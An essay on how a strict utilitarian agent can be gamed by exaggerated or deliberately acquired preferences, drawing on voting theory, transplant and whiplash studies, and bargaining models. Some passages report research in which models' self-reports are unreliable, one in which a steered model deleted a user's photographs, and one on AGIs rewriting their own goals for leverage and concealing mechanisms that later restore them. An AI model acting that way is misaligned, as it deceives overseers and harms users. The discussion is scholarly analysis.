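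If everyone ranks C first, C must win, so the mixture can't include a rule that only chooses between A and B. A rule that depends only on Ann's ballot must always elect her favourite, because everyone else might also rank that candidate first. Every rule in the mixture is therefore a dictatorship, and treating people alike means giving each of them the same chance to be the dictator.

In our three-way vote, random dictatorship gives each option a one-third chance of winning. The two exaggerators produced this same lottery, which has an expected total of 14.33. Random dictatorship also can never elect a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If half the voters value the three options at (10, 9, 0) and the other half at (0, 9, 10), the middle option is worth 9 to everyone, but random dictatorship never picks it and gives each voter 5 on average.

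Asking people how intense their preferences are doesn't do much to solve this problem either. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) summarises the main results. For rules that use reported utilities, Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that if people may be indifferent between any options, the only reasonable strategy-proof rules are weak forms of random dictatorship. In 2007, Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen arrived at random dictatorship again, assuming that each person has a single favourite.

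The word "reasonable" matters, because some strategy-proof rules do respond to intensity. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use one that Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz devised for three options, called the quadratic lottery. It draws a voter at random and looks at the score *a*, between 0 and 1, that this voter gives to their middle option. It then elects their favourite with probability (4 − a²)/6, their middle option with probability (1 + 2a)/6 and their least favourite with probability (1 − a)²/6. If the middle option is really worth *v*, the voter's expected utility is

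(4 − a² + v + 2av)/6,

which is highest when a = v. Our first voter, with v = 0.7, gets 0.865 from honesty and 0.783 from saying 0.

In our example, this lottery has an expected total of 14.97, slightly better than random dictatorship, but it sometimes elects a bad option. Even if everyone put A first, B halfway and C last, A would win only 62.5% of the time and C would win 4% of the time. Few people would call that reasonable, but this risk makes honesty worthwhile, because a voter who understates the middle option becomes more likely to get the worst one.

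### How much well-being an honest rule can secure

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure how much total utility can be lost when a voting rule must be strategy-proof. They rescale each voter's utilities so that the worst option is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. They then find the case in which the rule's expected total is the smallest share of the highest total that any option offers. With only two options, a majority vote always secures the full amount. With three options and many voters, the guaranteed shares are as follows.

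| Strategy-proof rule | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Pick an option at random | 0.333 |
| Random dictatorship | about 0.5 |
| Best rule that uses one random voter's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses everyone's rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Best rule that uses one random voter's scores | above 0.660 |
| Any rule at all | below 0.94 |

The last figure follows from a short argument about three voters. The first two like B best and the third likes C best, but A is worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 to them, so it has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for B. A rule that secured 94% of the highest total would have to elect A at least 54% of the time, which would give the first voter an expected utility of at most 0.84. If he claims that A is worth almost nothing to him, B has the highest reported total, and the rule has to favor B enough that his real expected utility is at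 least 0.88. He gains by lying, so the rule isn't strategy-proof.

The guarantees get much worse as the number of options, *m*, increases. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a rule that secures at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best total, and Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, improved this to a constant times m^(−2/3). With 1,000 options, m^(−2/3) is one hundredth. Lee says that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, but the proof covers only rules that use rankings or consult a single random voter, so a rule that uses everyone's scores might do better.

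These are worst cases, and the losses can be much smaller in ordinary ones. In our vote, random dictatorship achieves 84% of the best total and the quadratic lottery 88%. But the rescaling hides the differences that a strict utilitarian agent cares about most. If one of a hundred voters has a thousand times as much at stake as anyone else, random dictatorship still gives that voter a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding.

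Lederer relaxes the requirement that nobody can gain by lying, and applies it only to voters whose utilities belong to a given set. One of his rules elects an option for certain if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Suppose there are ten voters and *k* = 1. Eight rank B first, one ranks C first, and the tenth has utilities of (10, 7, 0) for A, B and C. If he names A, B has an 80% chance of winning and A and C have 10% each, so his expected utility is 6.6. If he names B, it wins for certain and he gets 7, so he lies. A voter with utilities of (10, 4, 0) in his place would expect 4.2 from honesty and get 4 from lying, so they would tell the truth. In general, voters cannot gain by lying under this rule if they prefer their first choice to their second at least *k* times as strongly as their second to their last.

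Lederer also proves that when voters are nearly indifferent between their two favourites, a rule that never elects an option everyone likes less than some other option can't be much more decisive than random dictatorship. With four or more options, it is also impossible to guarantee victory to an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, even if the set contains just one utility function for each ranking. These results could help an agent that already knew people felt much more strongly about their first choice than about the rest, but the agent was asking people for their scores because it didn't know such facts about intensity.

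### Why doubt is not enough

So far, the agent has believed everything it heard. Scepticism may not protect an agent that maximises expected utility, because it multiplies the size of each claim by the probability that the claim is true. Suppose Ben says that the humming hurts him at an intensity of 1,000,000,000, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that this is true. The claim still counts as 1,000, which is 250 times Ann's enjoyment. If the agent becomes a thousand times more sceptical, Ben can offset this by claiming an intensity a thousand times higher.

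Making a larger claim stops being an advantage only if the agent's confidence falls at least as fast as the claim's size grows. If the agent gives a claim of size N a probability of 1/N, every claim has an expected value of 1. If it uses 1/N², a claim of a billion has an expected value of one billionth.

This problem resembles Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described and named in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Whenever Pascal says he doesn't believe the promise, the mugger raises the reward, until even a minute chance of receiving it seems worth a wallet. Ben does the same, except that he offers relief from a pain he says he already has.

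The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a low prior probability to any claim that one person can affect a vast number of others. The agent could similarly doubt that one person's feelings outweigh those of a whole city, and doubt it more the larger the city. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's rule would make people reject such claims despite overwhelming evidence. Likewise, the agent might keep ignoring a real utility monster after every test had confirmed its pain.

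Another common remedy is to use bounded utilities, which can't exceed some maximum. If the agent won't count anyone's aversion as more than 100, a one-in-a-million chance that Ben is telling the truth adds no more than 0.0001. This works well against absurd claims but not against modest ones. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Ben is honest and that otherwise his aversion is 1. A claim of 32 then counts as 3.2 + 0.9 = 4.1, just enough to stop the humming. The bound also needs a justification. It is accurate if no mind can feel an aversion above 100, but if some minds can, the agent is ignoring part of what they feel and is no longer strictly utilitarian.

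The agent could also consider who would make such a claim. Suppose nine people in ten mind humming at 1 and one in ten minds it at 10, but everyone says 10 because it is to their advantage. The agent then learns nothing from the claim, so it uses the average aversion of 1.9, which is less than Ann's 4, and allows the humming every time.

| Agent | Average total |
|---|---|
| Knows everyone's real aversion | 2.7 |
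| Ignores the claims and uses the average | 2.1 |
| Believes every claim | 0 |

Scepticism recovers most of the loss in this case, but it harms the people who really suffer, because the agent can't tell their honest 10 from everyone else's exaggerated one. How well it works also depends on how common these people are. If more than a third of people really minded the humming at 10, the average would be above 4. The agent would then forbid the humming whenever anyone complained, even if the person complaining was lying.

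### Patients in intensive care

Organ transplants provide some of the best evidence that people overstate need when it earns priority. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder (2010) compared American liver transplants in the year before and the year after a reform on 1 March 2002. Under the old rules, a patient in intensive care went ahead of every local patient who wasn't, and transplant centres had considerable freedom to decide whom to put there. The new rules ignored intensive care and ranked patients by MELD score, which combines three blood measurements and is higher for patients more likely to die without a transplant.

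People had complained about the old system. Snyder cites press reports that some of the University of Illinois's intensive care patients spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard a liver was available. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, later fined the university $2 million.

Snyder's data cover 5,221 transplants before the reform and 5,368 after it, in 50 areas that each had first claim on the livers donated there. In 23 of the areas, a single centre did all the transplants. If centres were using intensive care to move their patients ahead of other centres' patients, the reform should have had a larger effect in the other 27, where centres had local competitors.

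| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recipients in intensive care, one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of recipients in intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, one centre | 29.35 | 30.73 |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, several centres | 26.00 | 31.26 |

Across the country, the share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker after the reform. Each additional centre in an area was associated with a further fall of about 3.6 percentage points. MELD scores also support this pattern, since patients in intensive care were healthier in areas with several centres than in areas with one before the reform, and this difference disappeared afterwards. The MELD result is less certain because it loses statistical significance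 in some of Snyder's models.

It is harder to show that the wrong people got the livers. If centres with rivals had been getting livers for their healthier patients, the average recipient in those areas should have become noticeably sicker once the tactic stopped working. Snyder found no sign of this. Even at the upper end of the estimate, an additional centre was associated with a rise of only 0.66 points in the average MELD score, which he equates with a difference of about 0.3% in one-year survival. He concludes that competing centres mostly moved their own sickest patients up the list, so their efforts cancelled out. Like the two voters who both exaggerated, the centres seem to have gained little, and they used up intensive care beds.

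Snyder warns that he can't prove competition caused the gaming, because areas with many centres may differ in other ways. He also doubts that moving a healthier patient up the list always does harm, since someone who gets a liver earlier may benefit more from it. The case also differs from overstating how much one cares, because the centres were acting on their patients' behalf and exaggerated illness rather than the intensity of a feeling. The study is therefore strong evidence that the centres overstated, but apart from the wasted beds, it gives little evidence of exploitation.

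The results for hearts are similar. Scanlon, Hollenbeak, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?*, found that centres facing more competition listed more patients in the most severe category. The link was no longer significant after 1999, when new rules clarified the criteria. Snyder notes that their data couldn't show whether the hearts had gone to the wrong patients.

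### Checking what someone feels

The liver reform replaced a decision that centres could manipulate with blood tests that are much harder to fake. No such test exists for how much Ben minds the humming. The agent could check whether he flinches when he thinks he is alone, or whether he has ever complained when he had nothing to gain. It could also penalise large claims, which would change his incentive to exaggerate but not measure how he feels. A good enough test would catch overstatement, but not a real aversion that Ben has acquired because having it benefits him.

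Artificial minds present a further difficulty, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of pain, fear and longing. They can reproduce these signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything, and without anyone intending to deceive. An animal's cry is better evidence of pain than a language model's words, because the animal hasn't learned from text how people in pain express themselves.

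Recent studies suggest that a model's statements about itself depend heavily on how someone asks. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models tended to report subjective experience when told to focus on their own act of focusing, but almost always denied it under the control prompts. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change of framing alone lowered self-ratings by about 1.5 points in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.4 in GPT-5.1, while ratings in the control condition moved by 0.3 or less. If rewording a situation has this much effect, the agent can't treat the ratings as measurements.

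A model's denial of sentience may be no more informative than a claim of it. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the small models tested deny being sentient and aren't lying. But a model's answer could match its internal representation of the facts and still be wrong about the model itself.

The reports would be more informative if models had some access to their own states that an outside observer lacks. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, thought they had found a minimal example of this when a model correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. However, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that when the experiment was repeated with more prompts and settings, models judged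 their own temperature no better than that of other models. They seemed to be inferring it from the text, as an outside observer could.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained a more positive result by inserting the internal pattern for a known concept into a model while it was running. The models, especially Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sometimes noticed the change and named the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the overall evidence for this kind of access as mixed.

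Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a similar method with pain. Earlier researchers had found a pattern of activity in some open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bodily sensations. Ferrara added this pattern to the internal activity of three such models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials, and the other two almost never did. Yet a simple statistical classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy.

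The pattern also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern. These results show that a model can fail to report a state that influences its behaviour. They don't show that the models felt pain, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

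The agent could compare what models say with what they do, as *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) does, assuming that agreement between the two makes each more credible. It could also look inside the model, as Ferrara did. Both methods are harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, but whoever trains the model can still manipulate them. After a little extra training, Ferrara's two smaller models learned to report the inserted state correctly on every new task. Training can presumably also teach a model to report a state that isn't there.

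## Why does it not help to check that the feelings are real?

Suppose the agent had a scanner that showed exactly how strongly Ben feels about the humming. Ben could no longer get his way by reporting a 10 when he feels a 1, but he could still get it by making himself feel a 10.

The scanner may even make things worse when people can change how they feel. If the agent takes Ben's word, Ben can get the humming stopped by lying, without being hurt by it. Once the agent checks, Ben has to make humming really hurt him before the agent will stop it.

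### The salmon case

In a well-known example of this problem from an online debate about offence, one writer imagined an alien prankster who secretly implants electrodes in the brains of everyone in Britain, so that pictures of salmon cause them real psychic pain. A feeling of wrongness ruins their day if they see such a picture, hear that someone has taken one or even think of taking one themselves. They politely ask other people to keep salmon photographs away from them. Hardly anyone needs salmon photographs badly, so it seems decent to agree.

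The writer wanted readers to compare the British with Muslims who are distressed by drawings of Muhammad. In both cases, people can spare others real pain by giving something up. He designed the British example to leave out blame, demands for respect and the suspicion that offended people want status. If the pain is equally strong and the pictures are equally valuable, a strict utilitarian agent has to treat the two cases alike.

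A critic replied that the example also left out incentives. The electrodes cause the same pain whether or not anyone gives in to the British, but human distress often depends on what it achieves. Children throw more tantrums if tantrums get them what they want, and a child in a tantrum is truly upset. The critic argued that because people are very good at spotting faked emotion, evolution has favoured brains that produce real distress when distress is likely to get results. The brain weighs the likely gains and losses outside awareness, and the person feels only the pain.

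He thought this made a naive utilitarian exceptionally easy to exploit. Most people give in to someone who flies into a rage over a trifle because a scene would be worse for everyone than giving up the trifle. A utilitarian would give in even without a scene, because the suffering is itself a reason to do so. So anyone who could come to care tremendously about everything they wanted would always get it.

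The first writer doubted that people could change themselves like this, or would want to. He would only take a pill that made him willing to die for Muhammad's honour if he already cared about it that much. Protesters had risked their lives and gone to prison over the drawings, so he thought they must have felt strongly before any such change.

Others answered that people can change gradually, by seeking out friends or political groups slightly more radical than they are. People may also want an act to stop for other reasons. For example, a group's members may gain influence if nobody mocks its beliefs, whether or not the mockery ever hurt them. Cultural evolution could also make people more easily offended without anyone choosing it, if those who take offence easily tend to do better.

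Another participant thought the incentive was weak, since he would gain nothing tangible by making others accommodate his sensitivities. He also pointed out that people who resented the demand could acquire sensitivities of their own. One side comes to feel real pain at the drawings and the other a real need to draw, while both tell themselves they are defending a principle.

The first writer eventually conceded that he was no longer convinced by his arguments for usually giving up offensive behaviour. But nobody in the debate had shown that any particular group's distress had grown because it was rewarded. The critic's plausible mechanism and familiar examples show that a sincere feeling might not have existed without the reward, but they don't show how often this happens.

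Participants also looked for ways to recognise an acquired sensitivity. One suggested that people who are naturally offended can be satisfied, while those who take offence strategically go on to demand more. Another noted that the British would gladly be rid of their electrodes, while religious believers think they are right to feel as they do. Neither test works well on Ben. He may want nothing except silence, in which case he would make no further demands. If the agent offers to reduce his aversion from 10 to 1, he'll refuse, because he would then have to put up with the humming. But someone born with an aversion of 10 has the same reason to refuse, so refusing doesn't show that the aversion was acquired.

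### What Ben gains by really suffering

Suppose Ben loses *k* units of utility in acquiring the sensitivity, perhaps by brooding on the sound for hours. Humming would now hurt him at an intensity of 10. The agent measures this correctly and forbids the humming, so Ben never feels that pain. He avoids his original loss of 1 but loses *k*, so he gains overall whenever *k* is less than 1. Total utility falls from 3 to −*k*.

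Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the humming continues anyway, because the agent refuses to stop it or makes a mistake. Ben's expected loss is 10p + k, so acquiring the sensitivity pays when

10p + k < 1.

If *k* is 0.2, it pays as long as *p* is below 8%.

| | Ben's expected loss | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps his aversion of 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Aversion of 10, humming never continues | 0.2 | −0.2 |
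| Aversion of 10, humming continues 5% of the time | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Aversion of 10, humming continues 20% of the time | 2.2 | −1.4 |

Once Ben's aversion is 10, refusing lowers the total every time, so a strict utilitarian agent will refuse only by mistake.

Ben's potential suffering works like a threat that he seldom has to carry out, except that it would harm Ben himself rather than the person who must give in. That makes it closer to a hunger strike, which works on people who care whether the striker lives.

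An aversion of 5 would also outweigh Ann's enjoyment, so Ben doesn't need one as strong as 10. It leaves him better off when 5*p* + *k* is less than 1, so with the same *k* he could tolerate failures up to 16% of the time. But if he doesn't know how much Ann enjoys humming, a stronger aversion may be safer. Suppose her enjoyment is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Ben would then lose the argument half the time with an aversion of 5, for an average loss of 2.5, but he would always win with an aversion of 9.

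The minefield objection has some force here. Ben gains at most 1, the annoyance he started with, and he still has his new aversion when he leaves the office. Suppose he also hears humming on the bus, a tenth as much as he used to hear at work. His annoyance there rises from 0.1 to 1, which cancels nine tenths of his gain at the office before we subtract *k*. Anyone who dislikes him also has a new way to hurt him. Acquiring a sensitivity therefore benefits a person most when the agent controls nearly everything that could trigger it. People would have more reason to do it under an agent with authority over a whole society than under an office manager.

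Ann can also retaliate. Suppose she comes to resent being silenced, so that silence gives her a utility of −7, while humming still gives her 4. The totals below leave out any utility lost in acquiring these feelings.

| Feelings | Total with humming | Total with silence | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they were at first | 3 | 0 | Humming |
| Ben's aversion rises to 10 | −6 | 0 | Silence |
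| Ann's resentment rises to 7 | −6 | −7 | Humming |
| Ben's aversion rises to 12 | −8 | −7 | Silence |

When only Ben had changed, nobody felt the pain he had set himself up to feel. Now that both have changed, one of them suffers whatever the agent does, and each has a reason to intensify their preferences again.

### Emotions as commitments

Economists have long argued that sincere emotions can help people get their way. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain in a bargain by committing to an action they would otherwise abandon. Jack Hirshleifer applied this to feelings in a 1987 essay, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. If someone is known to lose control when cheated, others can believe they will take revenge even when it wouldn't be worth the trouble.

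Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) illustrates this with a briefcase worth $200. If a thief takes it, the owner can get it back only by spending a day in court, which would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief can steal it safely if he expects the owner to avoid a net loss. But if the owner is known to become furious and go to court regardless, the thief leaves the briefcase alone. The owner's anger protects his briefcase, and he keeps his earnings because he never has to act on that anger.

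This only works if other people can recognise the owner's temper in advance. Otherwise his anger still harms him but doesn't deter the thief. Frank therefore discusses at length the signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as facial expressions and tone of voice. Ben has an easier task, because the agent is trying to find out what Ben feels. The scanner, which was supposed to protect the agent, gives Ben a reliable way to prove that his aversion is real.

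Ben's pain can also influence the agent without changing what Ben does. The owner's anger influences others because it would lead him to go to court, but the agent would respond to Ben's pain even if Ben sat quietly at his desk while Ann hummed.

### When distorted preferences pay

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a general version of this idea. In their model, the payoff a player tries to maximise can differ from their actual payoff, such as money or number of descendants. The difference is a "disposition", such as altruism, spite or overconfidence. A disposition affects the player's actual payoff directly, by changing what they do, and indirectly, by changing what others do in response.

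Suppose, for example, that two bakers each decide how many trays of bread to bake, and the profit on every tray is 12 minus the total number of trays. If both care only about money, each bakes 4 trays and earns 16. If the first baker also enjoys the work, and feels as though each tray earned an extra 3, the outcome changes. The second baker knows this and expects a lot of bread on the market, so she bakes less. The first bakes 6 trays and the second bakes 3.

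| First baker's enjoyment per tray | Earnings if the second baker knows | Earnings if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 0.3 | 16.38 | 15.98 |
| 3 | 18.00 | 13.75 |

A small distortion costs the first baker almost nothing directly, because he was already baking the most profitable amount, and small changes around a maximum make little difference. But the second baker's response noticeably affects the first baker's income. Heifetz and colleagues show that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion in one direction or the other benefits the player. So if more successful types become more common over time, the population won't end up consisting only of people who maximise their actual payoffs.

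The theorem tells us only a limited amount about Ben because it assumes that people choose from a continuous range, such as quantities of bread. In the office, the agent can only allow or forbid humming, so raising Ben's aversion from 1 to 1.1 achieves nothing.

The theorem's second assumption is that success means actual payoffs, regardless of how the player feels. Suppose the agent decides how many hours a week Ann may hum, and *h* hours give her 8h − h²/2 units of utility. If each hour lowers Ben's utility by *b*, the agent maximizes the total by allowing 8 − b hours. With *b* at 1, Ben hears 7 hours of humming and loses 7 units. If *b* rises to 2, he gets an extra hour of quiet but loses 12 units, because each of the remaining 6 hours hurts twice as much. If quiet helped people sleep, earn money or raise children, this sensitivity could spread through a population even as it made the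 people who had it more miserable. Nobody who cared about how they felt would choose it unless they could raise *b* above 7, where the total loss falls below the original 7 units.

The main results also assume that players can see one another's preferences perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues relax this assumption in one example, where distorted preferences survive even though players observe them with some error. They don't have a general result for imperfect observation, partly because such games often have many equilibria with conflicting implications.

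Mimics are another threat to these results. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, mutants can invade a population that behaves inefficiently by copying its behaviour towards others while cooperating efficiently among themselves. The paper adds that the difficulty of learning and carrying out complicated strategies may also affect which ones survive. In the office, a mimic would look as pained as Ben without risking real pain. If mimicry worked, nobody would need to acquire a real sensitivity. A scanner that catches mimics removes this easier option, so people would have to acquire the real feeling to win.

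### Agents that can rewrite what they want

People can't choose how strong their aversions are, but an artificial mind might be able to. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an artificial general intelligence that can change its own goals. In one example, two agents must agree on how to divide $100, or both get nothing. If one modifies itself so that it would lose an enormous amount of utility by accepting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. But if both do this, they can't agree and both get nothing, much as Ann and Ben both risk real suffering once both have become sensitive.

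An agent normally has a reason to keep the goals it has. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and considers wanting thumbtacks instead, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result. The pill raises the same difficulty. Miller and colleagues answer that the change has to be worthwhile by the agent's old goals. They think this will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its utility function.

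The agent can't keep its old goals and just act as if they had changed, because the other side is responding to the goals themselves. The agent would do even better if it could fool everyone without changing, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. It might prove what it wants by revealing its code, or by letting a trusted program inspect the code and report only the utility function. Others may also worry about a hidden mechanism that will later restore the old goals.

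An agent can also use an extreme aversion to get its enemies to do what it originally wanted. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that wants paperclips expects to meet hostile agents later, so it gives itself a terrible aversion to green paperclips and lets others know. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, as its former self would have wanted. Similarly, if Ben secretly wanted a noisy office, he could acquire an aversion to noise and rely on spiteful colleagues to make it, as long as the utilitarian agent didn't intervene.

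These are theoretical arguments about goals, and a strict utilitarian agent would ignore the demand for $80 if no real feeling prompted it. But if a mind could edit its feelings as easily as its goals, *k* would be close to zero, and the mind would gain by acquiring a sensitivity whenever 10p was less than 1.

### Rules that make people more easily offended

Feelings can also respond to rewards without anyone planning it. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, argues that laws against offensive conduct may increase how much offence people feel. He criticizes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the law may in principle restrict such conduct because offence takes over a person's attention, as a foul smell or a piercing noise does.

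Simpson distinguishes "raw" offence, an immediate feeling of aversion, from "processed" offence, which lasts longer and depends on how someone interprets what happened. Most people recoil from a photograph of a face with a gunshot wound, but someone who sees it in a book they chose to read about war will probably get over it sooner than someone who sees it on their Facebook feed. A law against offensive conduct encourages people to take their first reaction seriously, which makes them more likely to dwell on it until it becomes anger or a demand for compensation, even if they don't intend this or exaggerate anything.

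Simpson calls this the "Backfiring Problem" and accepts that evidence could prove him wrong. He also doubts that it applies to ordinary nuisances, since reactions to loud noises and bad smells vary less between cultures than ideas about what is offensive. If Ben dislikes humming as he would dislike a dripping tap, a rule against it may not make him more sensitive. The rule is more likely to do so if he is upset because Ann knows he dislikes humming and hums anyway. Simpson's argument gives an agent a reason to expect more offence if it always gives in, but doesn't settle whether the agent should leave offence out of the sum.

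### Whiplash in Saskatchewan

Injury compensation can be used to test whether suffering responds to rewards. Until 1 January 1995, people hurt in traffic accidents in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan could claim money for pain and suffering. The province then switched to a no-fault system without these payments. *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering* (Cassidy, Carroll, Côté and colleagues, 2000) studied claims from the six months before the change and the year after it. Of 9,006 potentially eligible claimants, 7,462 met the study's criteria for whiplash, a neck injury caused by a sudden jerk of the head.

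| | Last six months of the old system | First six months of the new system | Next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiplash claims per 100,000 people | 417 | 302 | 296 |
| Median days from injury to closure of the claim | 433 | 194 | 203 |

The rate of claims fell by 28% as soon as the system changed, and the median time to close a claim fell by 55%. Both stayed low in the second half of the year. The claim rate fell by 43% among men but only 15% among women.

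The fall in claims could mean that fewer people developed lasting neck pain, or equally that people with the same pain no longer thought a claim was worth filing. Similarly, insurers may have closed claims sooner because people had recovered, or because the new rules left less to dispute.

Cassidy and colleagues took the results as a sign of better recovery, partly because neck pain intensity, physical functioning and depressive symptoms were all strongly related to how long claims took to close under both systems. Insurance Journal (2000) likewise reported that people had less neck pain and functioned better as their claims settled. Critics writing for the trade publisher MPA Media replied that fewer and shorter claims are no surprise if insurers control when claims close, and that it was still unclear whether patients had benefited.

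The link between pain and closure doesn't settle this dispute. If insurers had started closing every claim in half the time while people recovered at the same rate as before, those in the most pain would still have had the longest claims, so pain and closure time would have been just as strongly related. To show that people recovered faster, researchers need to compare people's pain under each system at the same time after injury.

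New South Wales, Australia, later ended payments for pain and suffering after whiplash, which allowed a comparison closer to this. Researchers interviewed three groups of injured people by telephone two years after their accidents. The interviewers didn't know what the study was testing. People injured after the reform were in better health than those injured before it. The interviews are better evidence of how people felt than the closing of a claim, though they still rely on what people said. The reform also introduced treatment guidelines and gave people earlier access to treatment, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the lost payments.

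In 2002, Denmark increased whiplash compensation for permanent loss of earning capacity, which the government checks extensively. It also extended the period in which people could claim for temporary loss, which it doesn't check in the same way. Cassidy, Leth-Petersen and Pons Rotger (2018), in *What Happens When Compensation for Whiplash Claims Is Made More Generous?*, found that the reform increased the proportion of people on temporary disability. This supports the idea that compensation affects behaviour, but people may stay off work longer because they can afford to, without feeling more pain or pretending to.

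Even if compensation does make pain last longer, an injured driver differs from Ben, whose reward is silence that spares him the pain he has acquired, because the driver gets money and still has a sore neck. Few people would choose months of real pain for a modest payment, so any effect on the pain itself probably comes from attention, worry or expectations rather than a deliberate choice. The whiplash studies are good evidence that rewards affect claims, but weaker evidence that they affect suffering.

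### Tantrums at bedtime

Small children may be a clearer case, because they are less able than an insurance claimant to plan a deception. In *The Elimination of Tantrum Behavior by Extinction Procedures* (1959), the psychologist Carl Williams described a 21-month-old boy who had been seriously ill for much of his life and was used to constant care. He screamed if an adult left his bedroom before he was asleep, so his parents and an aunt took turns staying with him, often for an hour or more.

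After getting medical advice that he was now well, the adults began putting him to bed, leaving the room and not going back. He screamed for 45 minutes the first time. By the tenth time he no longer cried, and he smiled as they left. About a week later, he fussed when his aunt put him to bed, and she went back in and stayed until he fell asleep. The tantrums returned. The family ignored them again until they stopped, and the parents reported no more bedtime tantrums over the next two years.

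The aunt's lapse makes this more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. If the boy had been outgrowing his tantrums, they probably wouldn't have returned as soon as they worked again and faded once they stopped working. But he was only one child, and nobody planned the reversal as an experiment.

Williams measured minutes of crying, not how the boy felt. A child could learn that crying is useless and lie awake just as unhappy, but the boy's later smile counts against this. It's also hard to believe that a toddler was acting for 45 minutes. The most natural reading is that his distress was real and faded when it stopped bringing an adult back, as the critic in the salmon debate would have predicted. A scanner in the bedroom on the first night would presumably have shown intense distress, but it couldn't have shown that he would be smiling by the tenth bedtime.

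## Does benevolence invite exploitation or discourage it?

The boy's screams worked because his family cared about him. But a parent's care can also give a selfish child a reason to behave well. Suppose a parent has 10 units of money, her grown-up son has 6, and she always gives him enough to leave them with equal amounts. She gives him 2, and both end up with 8. Now suppose he could take 1 unit in a way that costs her 2. He would then have 7 and she would have 8, so she would give him only half a unit, and both would end up with 7.5. He would end up with half a unit less than before, so he doesn't take her money, even if he cares only about himself.

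This is an example of the rotten kid theorem, which the economist Gary Becker put forward in 1974. According to the theorem, if the head of a family cares about all its members and gives money to each of them, even the selfish ones will do whatever brings the family the most income. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) points out that the head isn't supposed to need a plan of rewards fixed in advance. The parent in our example does what seems best to her after her son has acted, as a strict utilitarian agent would, and never threatens him.

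### What the theorem requires

Bergstrom's version of the proof in *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (2005) assumes that the children care only about how much money they have to spend. They act first, and their actions determine the family's total income. The head of the family then divides that income as she likes. If she always wants every child to have more when there is more to divide, each child does best by making the total as large as possible.

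The order of events matters. If the parent hands over the 2 units first, both have 8. Her son can then gain 1 in a way that makes her lose 2, leaving him with 9 and her with 6. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid*, credits this point to Jack Hirshleifer, who illustrated it with King Lear. Lear gives his kingdom to his daughters before he finds out how they will treat him.

For her benevolence to discourage exploitation, the parent also has to be giving her son money. If she starts with 7 and he starts with 9, she has no reason to give him any and no power to take any. He can then gain 1 by doing something that loses her 2, which leaves him with 10 and her with 5. This matters less for an agent that controls everybody's resources, because it can take from people as well as give to them.

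The most demanding condition concerns what the children care about. Bergstrom shows that the theorem holds in general only if each child's utility has the form

uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where *a* lists what everyone in the family does, xᵢ is the money child *i* spends, and Bᵢ is whatever else that child gets from everyone's actions. The multiplier A has to be the same for all the children. One child's behaviour may make money more valuable to everybody, but it can't make money more valuable to him than to his sister. If it could, he might gain by doing something that made the family poorer but made his own utility "cheaper" for the parent to raise.

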